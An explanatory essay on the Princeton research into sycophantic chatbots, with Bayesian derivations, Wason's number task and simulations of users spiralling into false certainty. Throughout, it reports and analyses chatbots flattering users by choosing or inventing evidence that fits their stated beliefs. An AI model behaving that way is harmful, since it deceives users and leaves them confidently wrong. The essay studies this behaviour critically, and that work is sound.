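# The Princeton study of sycophantic AI, belief and false certainty

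## What the Princeton study claimed and the ideas it rests on

A chatbot that picks its examples to suit what a user already believes can make the user surer of that belief without bringing them closer to the truth. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University argue this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, which they posted as a preprint on 15 February 2026. The paper combines a mathematical analysis of how an ideal reasoner would respond to such evidence with an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden number rule with a chatbot's help. Those who saw random examples of the rule found it about five times as often as those who used an unmodified chatbot.

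In cognitive science, "rational analysis" means working out what a perfectly sensible reasoner would do in some situation, then checking whether people do the same. If such a reasoner also becomes overconfident when it takes the chatbot's examples at face value, then the user's gullibility or vanity can't be the whole explanation.

The paper later went to CogSci 2026, the Cognitive Science Society's meeting in Rio de Janeiro and the main annual conference in the field. Princeton University (2026) listed it among the posters and linked to a full paper, while several other posters on the list have only an abstract. The society has usually published accepted full papers in its proceedings, whether they were presented as talks or posters.

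### Sycophancy and hallucination

Much of the public worry about chatbots has been about hallucination, in which a chatbot presents a false statement as fact, such as an invented court case or a drug interaction that doesn't exist. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to favour what the user believes or wants to hear over what is true or useful. Batista and Griffiths distinguish the two by their effect on the user's evidence. Hallucination adds falsehoods to that evidence, while sycophancy biases which evidence the user sees, so it can mislead the user even if everything they read is true.

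Suppose someone who already thinks coffee is good for them asks a chatbot about it, and gets back five well-documented benefits and nothing about sleep or anxiety. An ordinary fact-check of the five claims would turn up no errors, because the fault lies in what the chatbot left out.

Other researchers define sycophancy more broadly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) include any excessive agreement, flattery or validation. Calling a user's bad business plan brilliant is sycophancy by that definition, though it has little to do with selecting evidence. A chatbot that states something false because it suits the user is both hallucinating and being sycophantic. The Princeton argument concerns evidence chosen because it fits the user's stated belief, not plain praise.

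### What Gary Marcus made of it

The paper reached a wider public in early March 2026 through Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. In *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, a post online by 4 March, he called these models "an epistemic nightmare". He described sycophantic AI as a personal echo chamber that can keep people from finding good ideas, and saw consequences for education, science and mental health, perhaps even for politics and decisions about war. He wrote that essentially anyone who uses a chatbot is at risk. He also highlighted the paper's phrase "delusion-like epistemic states" and closed by telling readers who want truth to go elsewhere.

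The remark about good ideas stays close to the evidence, since people in the experiment missed the rule when the chatbot gave them agreeable examples. "Anyone who uses a chatbot" is a much broader claim than one number puzzle can support. Batista and Griffiths say that their task is abstract and low-stakes, and they leave open whether the same thing happens with deeply held political or social beliefs. They add that the task did not cause anyone to lose touch with reality.

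### Wason's number task

The Princeton experiment uses a modified version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in London more than sixty years earlier. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) describes how he gave it to 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time. Each student learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule that the experimenter had in mind. The student then wrote down three numbers of their own, with a reason for choosing them, and the experimenter said whether they fitted the rule. The student kept trying new sets of three, recording the answers, and was to announce the rule only when highly confident of it. If the announcement was wrong, the experimenter said so and the student carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

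The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Six of the 29 students (21%) got it right on their first announcement. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers go up in twos, and one never announced a rule.

Wason printed some of the students' records, which show how examples that fit a guess can mislead. A 19-year-old tried 1-3-5, 16-18-20 and 99-101-103, all of which fitted the rule. She concluded that the numbers could "hardly have any other connection" and wrongly announced that the rule was a progression of adding two. She gave up at the 45-minute limit. A 25-year-old also began with regular intervals, using even numbers, but then tried 6-4-2 (which did not fit), 8-54-98 and 1-17-23, and found the rule in nine minutes.

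Students whose first answer was right had tried an average of eight triples before giving it, while the others had tried fewer than four. The successful students also wrote down many more triples that did not fit their own stated ideas.

A "no" from the experimenter was often less useful than it seemed. The triple 6-4-2 gets a "no", but a student who believes the numbers go up in twos expects that answer, so the belief survives. A triple such as 1-17-23 disproves the belief, because it breaks the student's rule but still gets a "yes". The random examples in the Princeton experiment worked the same way, fitting the true rule but violating what people expected.

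Wason pointed out that his students might have assumed only one rule could fit 2-4-6 if they were used to number-series puzzles, which have one right continuation. Being told they were wrong helped a good deal. Of the 13 students who made exactly one wrong announcement, ten got the rule at the next attempt and the other three announced nothing more. Outside the laboratory, Wason remarked, nobody is on hand to tell us whether our inferences are right. A chatbot could sometimes do that, which is part of why it matters if it agrees with us instead.

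### Positive testing

Wason took his results as a sign that people look for confirming evidence and neglect the rest. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought this too harsh. They argued that the students mostly used positive testing, which means checking a hypothesis (the rule or claim a person currently thinks is true) only with cases that should occur if it is true. Someone who does this need not be protecting a favourite idea, because a positive test can come back "no" and show that the hypothesis is wrong.

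Testing only cases that fit a hypothesis is a problem when the hypothesis is narrower than the truth. Every triple that goes up in twos is also in increasing order, so a student who tests only triples that go up in twos will always hear "yes". Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer that believes television is the way to advertise its products, when any visual medium would work. Every television campaign succeeds, so the firm never learns that magazine advertising would work too.

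The advice changes when the hypothesis relates to the truth differently. If the true rule is "consecutive even numbers" and the student's hypothesis is still "going up in twos", the hypothesis is too broad, and the positive test 1-3-5 exposes the mistake at once. A student who tried only triples they expected to fail would never discover it, because any triple that doesn't go up in twos also breaks the true rule.

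Klayman and Ha also worked out when positive testing is the better bet. Call the share of all cases that have the property in question *p*, and suppose the hypothesis is about the right size, so that it also picks out a share *p* of all cases, though not exactly the right ones. Then

chance that a positive test exposes the error = chance that a negative test does × (1 − *p*) / *p*

where a negative test is a case that the hypothesis predicts will lack the property. If *p* is 10%, a positive test is nine times as likely to reveal the mistake. Looking for a rare disease among people thought to be safe from it is a search for a needle in a haystack; it is far easier to find healthy people in the supposed risk group. Many of the things people want to explain are rare in this sense, so the habit often serves them well. Wason had built a task in which it fails.

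Batista and Griffiths changed the hidden rule to "even numbers", which Klayman and Ha had also discussed as an example. With that rule, a person who guesses "going up in twos" can still discover the mistake by positive testing, because 1-3-5 fits the guess but would get a "no". Positive testing can't correct the guess "even numbers going up in twos", because every triple that fits it is made of even numbers. How hard it is to discover the mistake therefore depends partly on the first guess. The larger change was that the Princeton participants got their examples from a chatbot, whereas Wason's students made up their own.

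### The same problem in search engines

The pattern seen with number triples also appears in the questions people bring to a computer, and did so before chatbots. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants, most of them using Google or a search page built by the researchers. The researchers first asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and crime, and what they would type to learn more. A rater who didn't know the purpose of the study judged which way each search term leaned. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way, depending on the topic, and they tended to lean towards what the person already believed. The correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24), and most people typed something neutral.

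Slanted search terms had a much stronger effect. In six further studies, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to opposite searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", then asked for their opinions. Opinions followed the search term on every topic. The gap between the groups ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy, which is very large for a single search. When the researchers showed 251 other people identical results on caffeine under different search terms, their beliefs did not differ, so the effect came from the search results rather than the wording of the search. The difference could also carry over into behaviour. Among 346 Dutch students, 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits took home a caffeinated energy drink rather than a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its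 risks.

Few people seem to word their searches deliberately to confirm what they already think. When participants chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure of, only 8% said they had done so. When a modified search page or chatbot returned broader results, people's beliefs shifted, and they rated the broader results as no less useful or relevant. This supports the Princeton paper's starting point that people who respond sensibly to what they see can still go wrong if what they see is one-sided.

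One of the studies used replies from ChatGPT 3.5 in place of Google results. Opposite queries again moved opinions apart, by about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though the replies acknowledged the other side. The gap was smaller than Google's for nuclear energy and larger for crime, so the chatbot was not clearly worse than Google. Marcus's advice to go elsewhere for the truth therefore looks less safe, at least for people who would turn to a search engine.

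Still, Leung and Urminsky measured which way people's opinions leaned but not how certain people were, and questions such as whether bitcoin is good for society have no correct answer. The Princeton study needed a measure of confidence and a task with a known answer, and Wason's puzzle could serve as the task.

### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

The remaining piece is the arithmetic of changing one's mind. A prior is the probability a person gives to a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *d*,

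P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*d*)

The term on the left is the posterior. P(*h*) is the prior, P(*d* | *h*) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(*d*) is how likely the evidence is overall, across every hypothesis being considered. Evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis when it is more likely under that hypothesis than it is overall.

Suppose you know nothing about a restaurant and put the chance that it is good at 50%. Suppose also that 80% of the reviews of good restaurants are favourable, as are 40% of the reviews of poor ones. If you read one review at random and it is favourable, the posterior probability that the restaurant is good is 0.8 × 0.5 divided by (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 67%. That becomes the prior for the next review. A second favourable review raises the probability to 80%, and a third raises it to 89%.

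Now suppose the owner picks the three reviews you see. A poor restaurant with fifty reviews has about twenty favourable ones, so its owner could also show you three. Three good reviews chosen this way are as likely if the food is bad as if it is good, so your estimate should stay at 50%. A Bayesian agent, an idealised reasoner who revises probabilities exactly as Bayes' rule requires, would stay at 50% if it knew who had picked the reviews. If it thought they were a random sample, it would apply the rule correctly and arrive at 89%.

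## Why evidence chosen to fit a belief raises confidence but not knowledge

A sycophantic chatbot is like a restaurant owner who asks what you expect of the food, then shows you reviews that match, instead of showing everyone the same good ones. Diners become more confident in whatever they expected, good or bad, regardless of how good the food is. The Princeton paper proves something close to this mathematically for a Bayesian agent who takes each example at face value.

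Batista and Griffiths model an agent that sees a first piece of evidence, *d₀*, which in the number task is the triple 2-4-6, and calculates the posterior probability P(*h* | *d₀*) of each rule it is considering. The agent then picks one hypothesis, *h∗*, to tell the chatbot, at random in proportion to the posteriors, so a rule it considers 90% likely has a 90% chance of being picked. The chatbot replies with a new example, *d₁*, the agent updates its probabilities, and the exchange repeats. The agent's final beliefs depend on where the chatbot gets its examples.

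### Three rules that fit 2-4-6

Suppose the agent considers only triples of even numbers from 2 to 20, with repeats allowed. It also considers only three rules, which it thinks equally likely at the start. "Rising by 2" allows 8 triples, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20. "Ascending evens" allows 120, and "any evens" allows all 1,000. The true rule is "any evens", as in the Princeton experiment.

The agent treats each example as a random draw from the true rule. The triple 2-4-6 then has a 1 in 8 chance of coming up if the rule is "rising by 2", but only 1 in 120 if it is "ascending evens" and 1 in 1,000 if it is "any evens". With equal priors, the posterior for "rising by 2" is

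(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/120 + 1/1,000) = 93.1%

The narrowest rule gains the most probability, because 2-4-6 is much less likely under the broader ones. The last two columns of the table show the agent's probabilities after one more example, which is either 8-10-12, chosen to fit the guess "rising by 2", or 14-2-8, drawn at random from all even triples.

| Rule | Triples allowed | After 2-4-6 | Then 8-10-12 | Or then 14-2-8 |
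|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising by 2 | 8 | 93.1% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Ascending evens | 120 | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Any evens (true) | 1,000 | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 100% |

Both examples fit the real rule, but one makes the agent almost certain of a mistaken belief, while the other immediately rules that belief out.

In this example, most of the false confidence comes from 2-4-6 itself, which raises confidence in "rising by 2" from 33% to 93% before the chatbot contributes anything. Only 8 of the 1,000 even triples rise by 2, so 2-4-6 is a very unrepresentative first example. Even an agent that began 90% sure of "any evens", with 5% on each of the other rules, would be 83% sure of "rising by 2" after 2-4-6 and 99.4% sure after the chatbot added 8-10-12.

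### Why random examples lead to the truth

With an unbiased chatbot, each new example comes from the true process and owes nothing to what the agent said. After *n* examples the agent's posterior is

P(*h* | *d₀*, …, *dₙ*) ∝ P(*h* | *d₀*) × P(*d₁* | *h*) × … × P(*dₙ* | *h*)

where ∝ means "equals, once we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1". Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

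log P(*h* | *d₀*) + log P(*d₁* | *h*) + … + log P(*dₙ* | *h*)

The first term stays fixed while the rest grows with every example, so the agent's starting opinion matters less and less. Over many examples, the average of the log terms approaches its expected value under the true process. The negative of that expected value is the cross-entropy between the truth and the hypothesis, which measures how surprising someone who believed *h* would find the examples on average. The total for each hypothesis is therefore roughly −*n* times its cross-entropy. As *n* grows, the gaps between hypotheses widen steadily, and the hypothesis with the lowest cross-entropy ends up with nearly all the probability.

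If the true rule were "ascending evens", for instance, its cross-entropy would be 6.9 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 120), against 10 bits for "any evens". With a difference of about 3 bits, each example multiplies the odds of the true rule over "any evens" by about eight. "Rising by 2" would have infinite cross-entropy because a triple such as 2-14-20 is impossible under that rule, and the first such triple eliminates it.

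An agent that sees unbiased evidence ends up certain of the true rule if it is considering that rule, because no hypothesis can have a lower cross-entropy than one that matches the truth exactly. If it isn't considering the true rule, it becomes certain of the closest hypothesis it is considering.

### Why agreeable examples teach a group nothing

Now the chatbot draws *d₁* from the agent's own hypothesis, P(*d* | *h∗*), and the agent, unaware of this, updates as before. Batista and Griffiths work out what the agent's posterior for some hypothesis *h* will be on average, across everything it might have stated and every example it might have received. Written with sums, which suit number triples, the average is

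Σ over *d₁*, Σ over *h∗*: [P(*d₁* | *h*) P(*h* | *d₀*) / P(*d₁* | *d₀*)] × P(*d₁* | *h∗*) P(*h∗* | *d₀*)

The part in square brackets is Bayes' rule. The part after it is the chance that the agent states *h∗* and then receives *d₁*. Since *h∗* does not appear inside the brackets, we can do the sum over *h∗* separately:

Σ over *d₁*: [P(*d₁* | *h*) P(*h* | *d₀*) / P(*d₁* | *d₀*)] × (Σ over *h∗*: P(*d₁* | *h∗*) P(*h∗* | *d₀*))

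The sum in round brackets takes every hypothesis, multiplies the chance of *d₁* under it by its current probability, and adds up the results. That is also how the agent calculates P(*d₁* | *d₀*), the denominator in Bayes' rule. The two cancel, leaving

Σ over *d₁*: P(*d₁* | *h*) P(*h* | *d₀*) = P(*h* | *d₀*)

because the chances of all possible examples under *h* add up to 1. On average the agent's probability for every hypothesis is what it was before the conversation. The chatbot produces examples with exactly the frequencies that the agent already expected, so on average there is nothing to learn from them.

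Suppose 10,000 agents have all seen 2-4-6, and each is then shown one more example that fits its own guess about the rule. About 9,347 of them see another triple that rises by 2 and become 99.6% sure of that rule. Another 587 see an ascending triple with different gaps and become 98.6% sure of "ascending evens". The remaining 66 see a triple that doesn't ascend and become certain of "any evens", which is correct, but all 66 had already guessed that rule before seeing the example. The average probability that the group gives the true rule is still 0.7%, although nearly every agent is now more confident in some rule.

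Thomas Griffiths had used the same cancellation almost twenty years earlier, for a different purpose. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007), each learner picks up a language from the previous learner's utterances and then produces utterances for the next. Over many generations, the languages come to reflect the learners' priors, whatever the first speaker said. Nobody in such a chain becomes unreasonably certain, because each learner starts afresh and hears only one predecessor, whereas a chatbot user remembers earlier exchanges, so their certainty can build from one to the next.

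Griffiths and Kalish also show that the result depends on the agent picking its hypothesis at random. When their learners always chose the most probable language instead, the outcome depended on how much information passed between generations as well as on the prior. In the chatbot case, if all 10,000 agents stated their best guess, they would all say "rising by 2" and see triples that rise by 2, and the average probability of the true rule would drop from 0.7% to below 0.01%. People asked for their hypothesis may well give the one they think most likely. If they do, and that hypothesis is wrong, the group moves further from the truth rather than just learning nothing.

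### Keeping a guess and changing it

Batista and Griffiths make two claims that rest on different assumptions about the conversation. Their claim that a population of agents makes no progress assumes that each agent draws a new hypothesis every round, while their claim that an individual agent becomes certain assumes that the chatbot draws repeatedly from one *h∗*, as if the agent never changed its mind.

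If the agent keeps the same hypothesis, the earlier cross-entropy argument applies with *h∗* in place of the truth. No rule fits examples drawn from *h∗* better than *h∗* itself, so the agent's confidence in *h∗* climbs towards 100%. In the number example, one more confirming triple after 8-10-12 raises the agent's confidence in "rising by 2" to 99.97%.

An agent that redraws its hypothesis might say "rising by 2" in one round and "ascending evens" in the next, and so receive examples of both. It still becomes certain of something. The cancellation holds in every round, so the average next value of the agent's probability for any hypothesis equals its present value. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale; a gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example. A martingale that has to stay between 0 and 1 must eventually settle down. This one can't settle at, say, 40%, because as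 long as the surviving hypotheses predict different examples, the next example will move it again. It must therefore settle at 0 or 1, where the agent is certain that the hypothesis is false or certain that it is true.

The averages also determine how likely an agent is to become certain of each hypothesis. If the average probability of a hypothesis stays at 6.2%, and every agent ends at either 0 or 100%, then 6.2% of agents must end at 100%. In the number example, 93.1% of agents become certain of "rising by 2", 6.2% of "ascending evens" and 0.7% of the true rule. In general, if an agent keeps redrawing its hypothesis, its chance of becoming certain of the truth equals the probability it gave the truth at the start. This follows from the Princeton model, though Batista and Griffiths do not spell it out. So changing your mind during the conversation does not protect you if the chatbot starts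 choosing evidence to fit your new belief.

The deduction rests on a 1949 theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob, which Fong, Holmes and Walker applied to statistics in *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021). In one demonstration, they took ten measurements with an unknown average and used a computer to generate a thousand more from its own predictions, updating the predictions after each one. Each run settled on a definite answer, but the answers differed between runs, and their spread matched the uncertainty left by the ten real measurements. The generated data removed the uncertainty within each run without adding any information about the true average.

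*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports a result from simulated conversations that agrees with this. An agent starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question and redraws its opinion before each of 100 rounds. With a chatbot that always flatters, half the agents became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. The match is only a weak check, since an even split is expected when two answers are evenly balanced. The simulated chatbot also picks the most persuasive reply it can, whereas the Princeton one draws at random from the stated hypothesis.

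### What happens if the examples must be true

The Princeton cancellation does not involve the true rule, because the chatbot draws its examples from the user's hypothesis, whether or not they fit that rule. This is slightly at odds with the paper's distinction between sycophancy and hallucination, since a chatbot that followed the formula exactly would sometimes have to make things up.

Every triple that fits the guess "even numbers rising by 2" also fits the true rule, "any evens", so a chatbot that shows only true examples has none to leave out. Suppose instead that the user guesses "any numbers going up in twos". Up to 20 there are 16 such triples, and half of them, such as 1-3-5, contain only odd numbers and break the true rule. The chatbot would have to leave those out, and an attentive user would start to notice. Each even triple doubles the odds of "even numbers going up in twos"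 against the user's broader guess. The user still grows wrongly surer about the twos, but learns that the numbers have to be even.

True but selective evidence produces no progress only when every case that fits the user's guess also fits the true rule. In other cases, the examples give the user some information because they must be true. Klayman and Ha found the same distinction for people who choose their own tests.

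### A user who knows how the chatbot chooses

The agent in the model calculates perfectly but is wrong about the chatbot. If it knew that the chatbot had picked *d₁* to fit *h∗*, it would use a different likelihood:

P(*d₁* | *h*, chosen to fit *h∗*) = P(*d₁* | *h∗*)

The right-hand side is the same whichever rule is true. An agent that knew the examples were chosen to fit its belief would therefore stay at 93.1% after 8-10-12 and after any number of similar triples. Batista and Griffiths say that their reasoner goes wrong because it assumes the chatbot is sampling from the truth. Its confidence rises only because it mistakes selected examples for independent ones. Later models take up the harder case of users who suspect a slant but don't know how strong it is.

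*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people make this mistake even when they know the evidence was chosen to match what they said. At a laboratory in Bonn, participants estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Participants had to pass a quiz on this procedure before starting, and they earned more for accurate estimates.

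In one round the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. Someone who saw 150 first and guessed "high" would see the four high numbers and could tell that the two missing ones were low. Low numbers average 70, so the best estimate was 110, whereas averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. Participants answered 119 on average. A control group, whose screens also showed a 70 for each missing number, answered 110.

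Across all eight rounds, people who had to allow for the missing numbers themselves gave estimates that were, on average, roughly halfway between the correct answer and the naive one. Many participants corrected fully, while many others did not correct at all. Feedback on earlier rounds didn't help, but an on-screen reminder to think about the unseen numbers cut the error by about half. Enke concludes that for many people the missing evidence doesn't come to mind. The experiment measured estimates, not certainty, and its number task was very different from a conversation. But these participants knew exactly how the computer was choosing, and most chatbot users don't know that about their chatbot, so the Princeton assumption looks realistic for many people and wrong for others.

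### How much credit an agreeable example deserves

The number example also assumes that the agent treats each triple as a random draw from the rule, which psychologists call strong sampling. Under the alternative, weak sampling, a triple eliminates the rules it contradicts but doesn't favor any of the remaining rules over the others. All three rules fit 2-4-6 and 8-10-12, so a user who assumed weak sampling would leave each at 33% and gain no confidence from agreeable examples. The false confidence therefore depends on strong sampling, but 14-2-8 would eliminate the two wrong rules under either assumption.

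Most people seem to be somewhere in between. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, describe a learner who thinks that a share θ of examples are random draws from the rule and that the rest carry no information. For an example that fits the rule, the likelihood becomes

P(*d* | *h*) = θ / (triples the rule allows) + (1 − θ) / (all possible triples)

In two experiments, they found that most people's generalisations fit a mixture of this kind, though individuals differed widely. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people favoured narrower hypotheses more often when the task made random sampling explicit, but not consistently.

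Applying the mixture to the number example shows that a little trust is enough to make the agent confident. If θ is only 10% and the 1,000 even triples are the only possible ones, the agent is 83% sure of "rising by 2" after 2-4-6 and 98% sure after 8-10-12. Partial scepticism about the examples slows this rise in confidence, but only giving agreeable examples no weight at all prevents it.

### What an ideal reasoner can show about real people

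The derivation supports the claim that users can be misled without being gullible. Even a careful reasoner would go wrong with one false assumption, so teaching people to reason more carefully would not be enough if they kept that assumption.

Chandra and colleagues go further and treat the ideal Bayesian as an upper limit on how well humans can resist a sycophantic chatbot. They reason that if even a perfect reasoner is vulnerable, ordinary people must be at least as vulnerable. This doesn't follow if the ideal Bayesian wrongly believes the chatbot is impartial. A stubborn user who ignores chatbots altogether would do better than such an agent, as would one who assumes weak sampling. Navarro and colleagues note that people have long been known to revise their beliefs more slowly than a simple application of Bayes' rule would suggest. That slowness is a fault in most settings, but it helps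 people resist a sycophantic chatbot.

Researchers have also long disagreed about whether Bayesian models describe human thinking at all. One critic is Gary Marcus, who later brought the Princeton study to public attention. In *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, Marcus and Davis (2013) argued that the theory of the mind as near-optimal at probabilistic inference was much less promising than people thought, that researchers adjusted their models after the fact, and that "probabilistic" does not mean the same as "rational". Griffiths and five other researchers replied in *Relevant and Robust* (Goodman, Frank and colleagues, 2015).

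Crupi and Calzavarini (2023) make a philosophical version of this complaint about rational analysis in *Critique of pure Bayesian cognitive science*. They accept using an ideal reasoner to generate predictions and then testing them. But how people ought to think is not evidence of how they do think, so when a Bayesian model and a rival fit the data about equally well, they object to preferring the Bayesian one because it makes people look rational.

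Their example is another of Wason's puzzles. People see four cards marked E, K, 2 and 7 and must say which to turn over to check the claim that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people turn over the E. Many turn over the 2, although it cannot disprove the claim, and few turn over the 7, which can. A Bayesian model reproduces this pattern if people assume that vowels and even numbers are rare, with typical versions putting their frequencies at 22% and 27%. Researchers settled on that assumption partly because of the known results, so the model's agreement with those results is weak support for the model.

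In replies that Crupi and Calzavarini quote, Griffiths and colleagues say that the Bayesian framework is a way to generate hypotheses, and that using it does not mean claiming that people are optimal. They add that anyone can rescue any theory by adjusting it, so the problem is not unique to Bayesian models.

The Princeton study does fairly well by this standard. Batista and Griffiths registered their predictions before collecting data, and the derivation doesn't require anyone to be rational, so Marcus can consistently reject the Bayesian theory of mind and still take the warning seriously. However, the predictions are weak because they concern only the direction of the effects. Agreeable examples should raise confidence and hinder discovery, but a person who follows no rule of probability and just feels a little surer whenever an example fits would behave the same way. A sharper test would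 tell some participants exactly how the chatbot picks its triples. A Bayesian agent would then stop gaining confidence, while someone who just likes to see a guess fit might not. The experiment's five conditions varied the chatbot's instructions but didn't include this comparison.

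## Models of longer conversations and of users who expect flattery

Many users probably suspect that a chatbot flatters them but don't know how often. The Princeton derivation covers an agent that trusts every example, and a small change to it covers one that knows exactly how the chatbot chose the examples. Suspicious users fall between the two. A week after the Princeton paper appeared in February 2026, Chandra and colleagues at MIT and the University of Washington posted simulations of 100-round conversations with both trusting and suspicious users.

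### How a simulated conversation works

The conversation is about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. One answer is true, and the user starts at 50% on each. Every round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to their current probabilities, as the Princeton agent does.
2. The chatbot privately collects two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one.
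3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it flatters, making whatever report best supports the opinion the user has just stated, true or not. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues varied the sycophancy rate, written π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran 10,000 conversations at each value. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer at any point in the conversation, an outcome they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

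A naive user thinks π is zero. For this user, each report that favours the false answer multiplies the odds on that answer by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5), and each report that favours the true one divides them by 1.5. The odds reach about 86 to 1 when misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by eleven, and 130 to 1 when they outnumber them by twelve, which takes the user past 99% (99 to 1) on the false answer.

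### What happens to users who trust the chatbot

This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot, because only 40% of reports are misleading. In the simulations, the rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and it reached 0.5 at π = 1.

The rules are simple enough that we can also calculate the rates without a simulation. The table gives the chance that a naive user ever becomes 99% sure of the false answer in a conversation with no time limit. Most of the figures are somewhat lower if the conversation stops after 100 rounds.

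| Sycophancy rate π | Chatbot free to invent | Chatbot limited to true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

The middle column rises steeply because the false belief starts to reinforce itself. A user who is nearly sure of the false answer almost always states it, and a chatbot that is free to invent then supports it in all of its flattering replies and 40% of its impartial ones. If π is above 1/6, more than half of all replies support the false answer, and the belief can last indefinitely. If π is below 1/6, a user can still reach 99% confidence in the false answer by chance, but accurate reports eventually correct the belief.

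When π = 1, the user hears only their own opinions. Under the model's rules, someone who first states the false answer ends up certain of it about 74% of the time, not always, because the user picks an opinion afresh every round. Chandra and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the effect when they say the first opinion decides which answer the user ends up believing.

A chatbot could mislead people by making things up, without flattering them, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated one that invents reports at random. It caused spirals, but significantly fewer than the flattering chatbot at every π above zero. Random inventions don't follow the user's opinion, so they can never make a report more likely to mislead than not. Even when every report is random, misleading ones outnumber the others by twelve at some point within 100 rounds in only about 23% of conversations, against 50% with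 constant flattery. The difference is due to sycophancy rather than hallucination.

### Limiting the chatbot to true facts

Chandra and colleagues then had the chatbot flatter only with true facts. When the user states the false answer, the chatbot can support it only if at least one of its two facts favors that answer, which happens 64% of the time. Spirals became much rarer among naive users, but they still grew more common as π rose, and even at π = 0.1 their rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot can use only true facts, π has to pass 5/12, or about 42%, before a firm false belief can sustain itself.

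How much truthfulness protects users depends on the number of facts the chatbot can choose from each round, which Chandra and colleagues set at two for convenience. With two facts, the chatbot often has none that supports the user's view. With ten, at least one would support the false answer 99.4% of the time, and a chatbot that flatters users with true facts would be almost as misleading as one that makes them up. A chatbot that can search the web has far more than two facts to choose from. Chandra and colleagues say that their broad results don't depend strongly on the settings. That may be right about the direction of the effects, but truthfulness could help much less than the simulation suggests.

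### Users who suspect flattery

Aware users know how the chatbot flatters but not how often, a rate called π. They begin by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then revise their beliefs about π and the question together. On average, these users estimated π quite well. When the chatbot flattered a lot, they discounted what it reported and stayed near 50% on the question, but when it flattered only a little, they mostly learned the truth.

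Aware users were still significantly more likely to spiral with a chatbot free to invent facts than with an impartial one when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upwards the rate fell, because users could detect such frequent flattery. With a chatbot limited to true facts, the risk was significantly raised at every π from 0.2 up, and aware users did worse than with the inventing chatbot. Chandra and colleagues suggest that flattery is harder to detect statistically when the chatbot selects facts than when it invents them.

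If a user who knows the chatbot may flatter keeps stating the false answer, a chatbot that always flatters and can invent facts agrees every time. An impartial chatbot would not, since it would agree only 60% of the time even if the user were right. A chatbot that always flatters but can use only true facts agrees 64% of the time. To the user, being wrong with this chatbot therefore looks almost the same as being right with an impartial one.

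A user could soon tell a truthful flatterer from an honest chatbot by arguing the other side. The flatterer would agree with the new opinion 84% of the time, while an honest chatbot would agree only 40% of the time if the user's original view were correct. But someone who has become confident rarely states the opposite opinion, and in the simulation never does so on purpose. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) recommend a test of this kind, in which users who are still undecided start several separate conversations, leaning slightly one way or the other, and check whether the chatbot gives conflicting evidence.

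### How large the remaining risk is

In the model, the danger to aware users is small but not zero. PPC Land, a marketing news site, pointed out that the scale on the chart for aware users stops at 1.5%, while the one for naive users runs to 60%.

There is also a mathematical limit, which Chandra and colleagues do not mention, on how often an aware user becomes falsely certain. The user's odds on the false answer start at 1 to 1. If their picture of the chatbot is right, those odds still average 1 however long the conversation lasts, so they can reach 99 to 1 in at most one conversation in 99. The limit applies to the average over all the values of π that the user thought possible, so the rate can be higher at some values and lower at others. Even with perfect reasoning and an honest chatbot, the rate is above zero, as the first row of the table shows. Aware users are "vulnerable" in the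 sense that a certain amount of flattery makes this rare mistake somewhat more common.

Chandra and colleagues answer that small rates matter when so many people use chatbots, and they quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who observed that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That's fair, but they chose plausible but arbitrary settings for their simulations, so we can't use the simulated rates to estimate how many real users are at risk.

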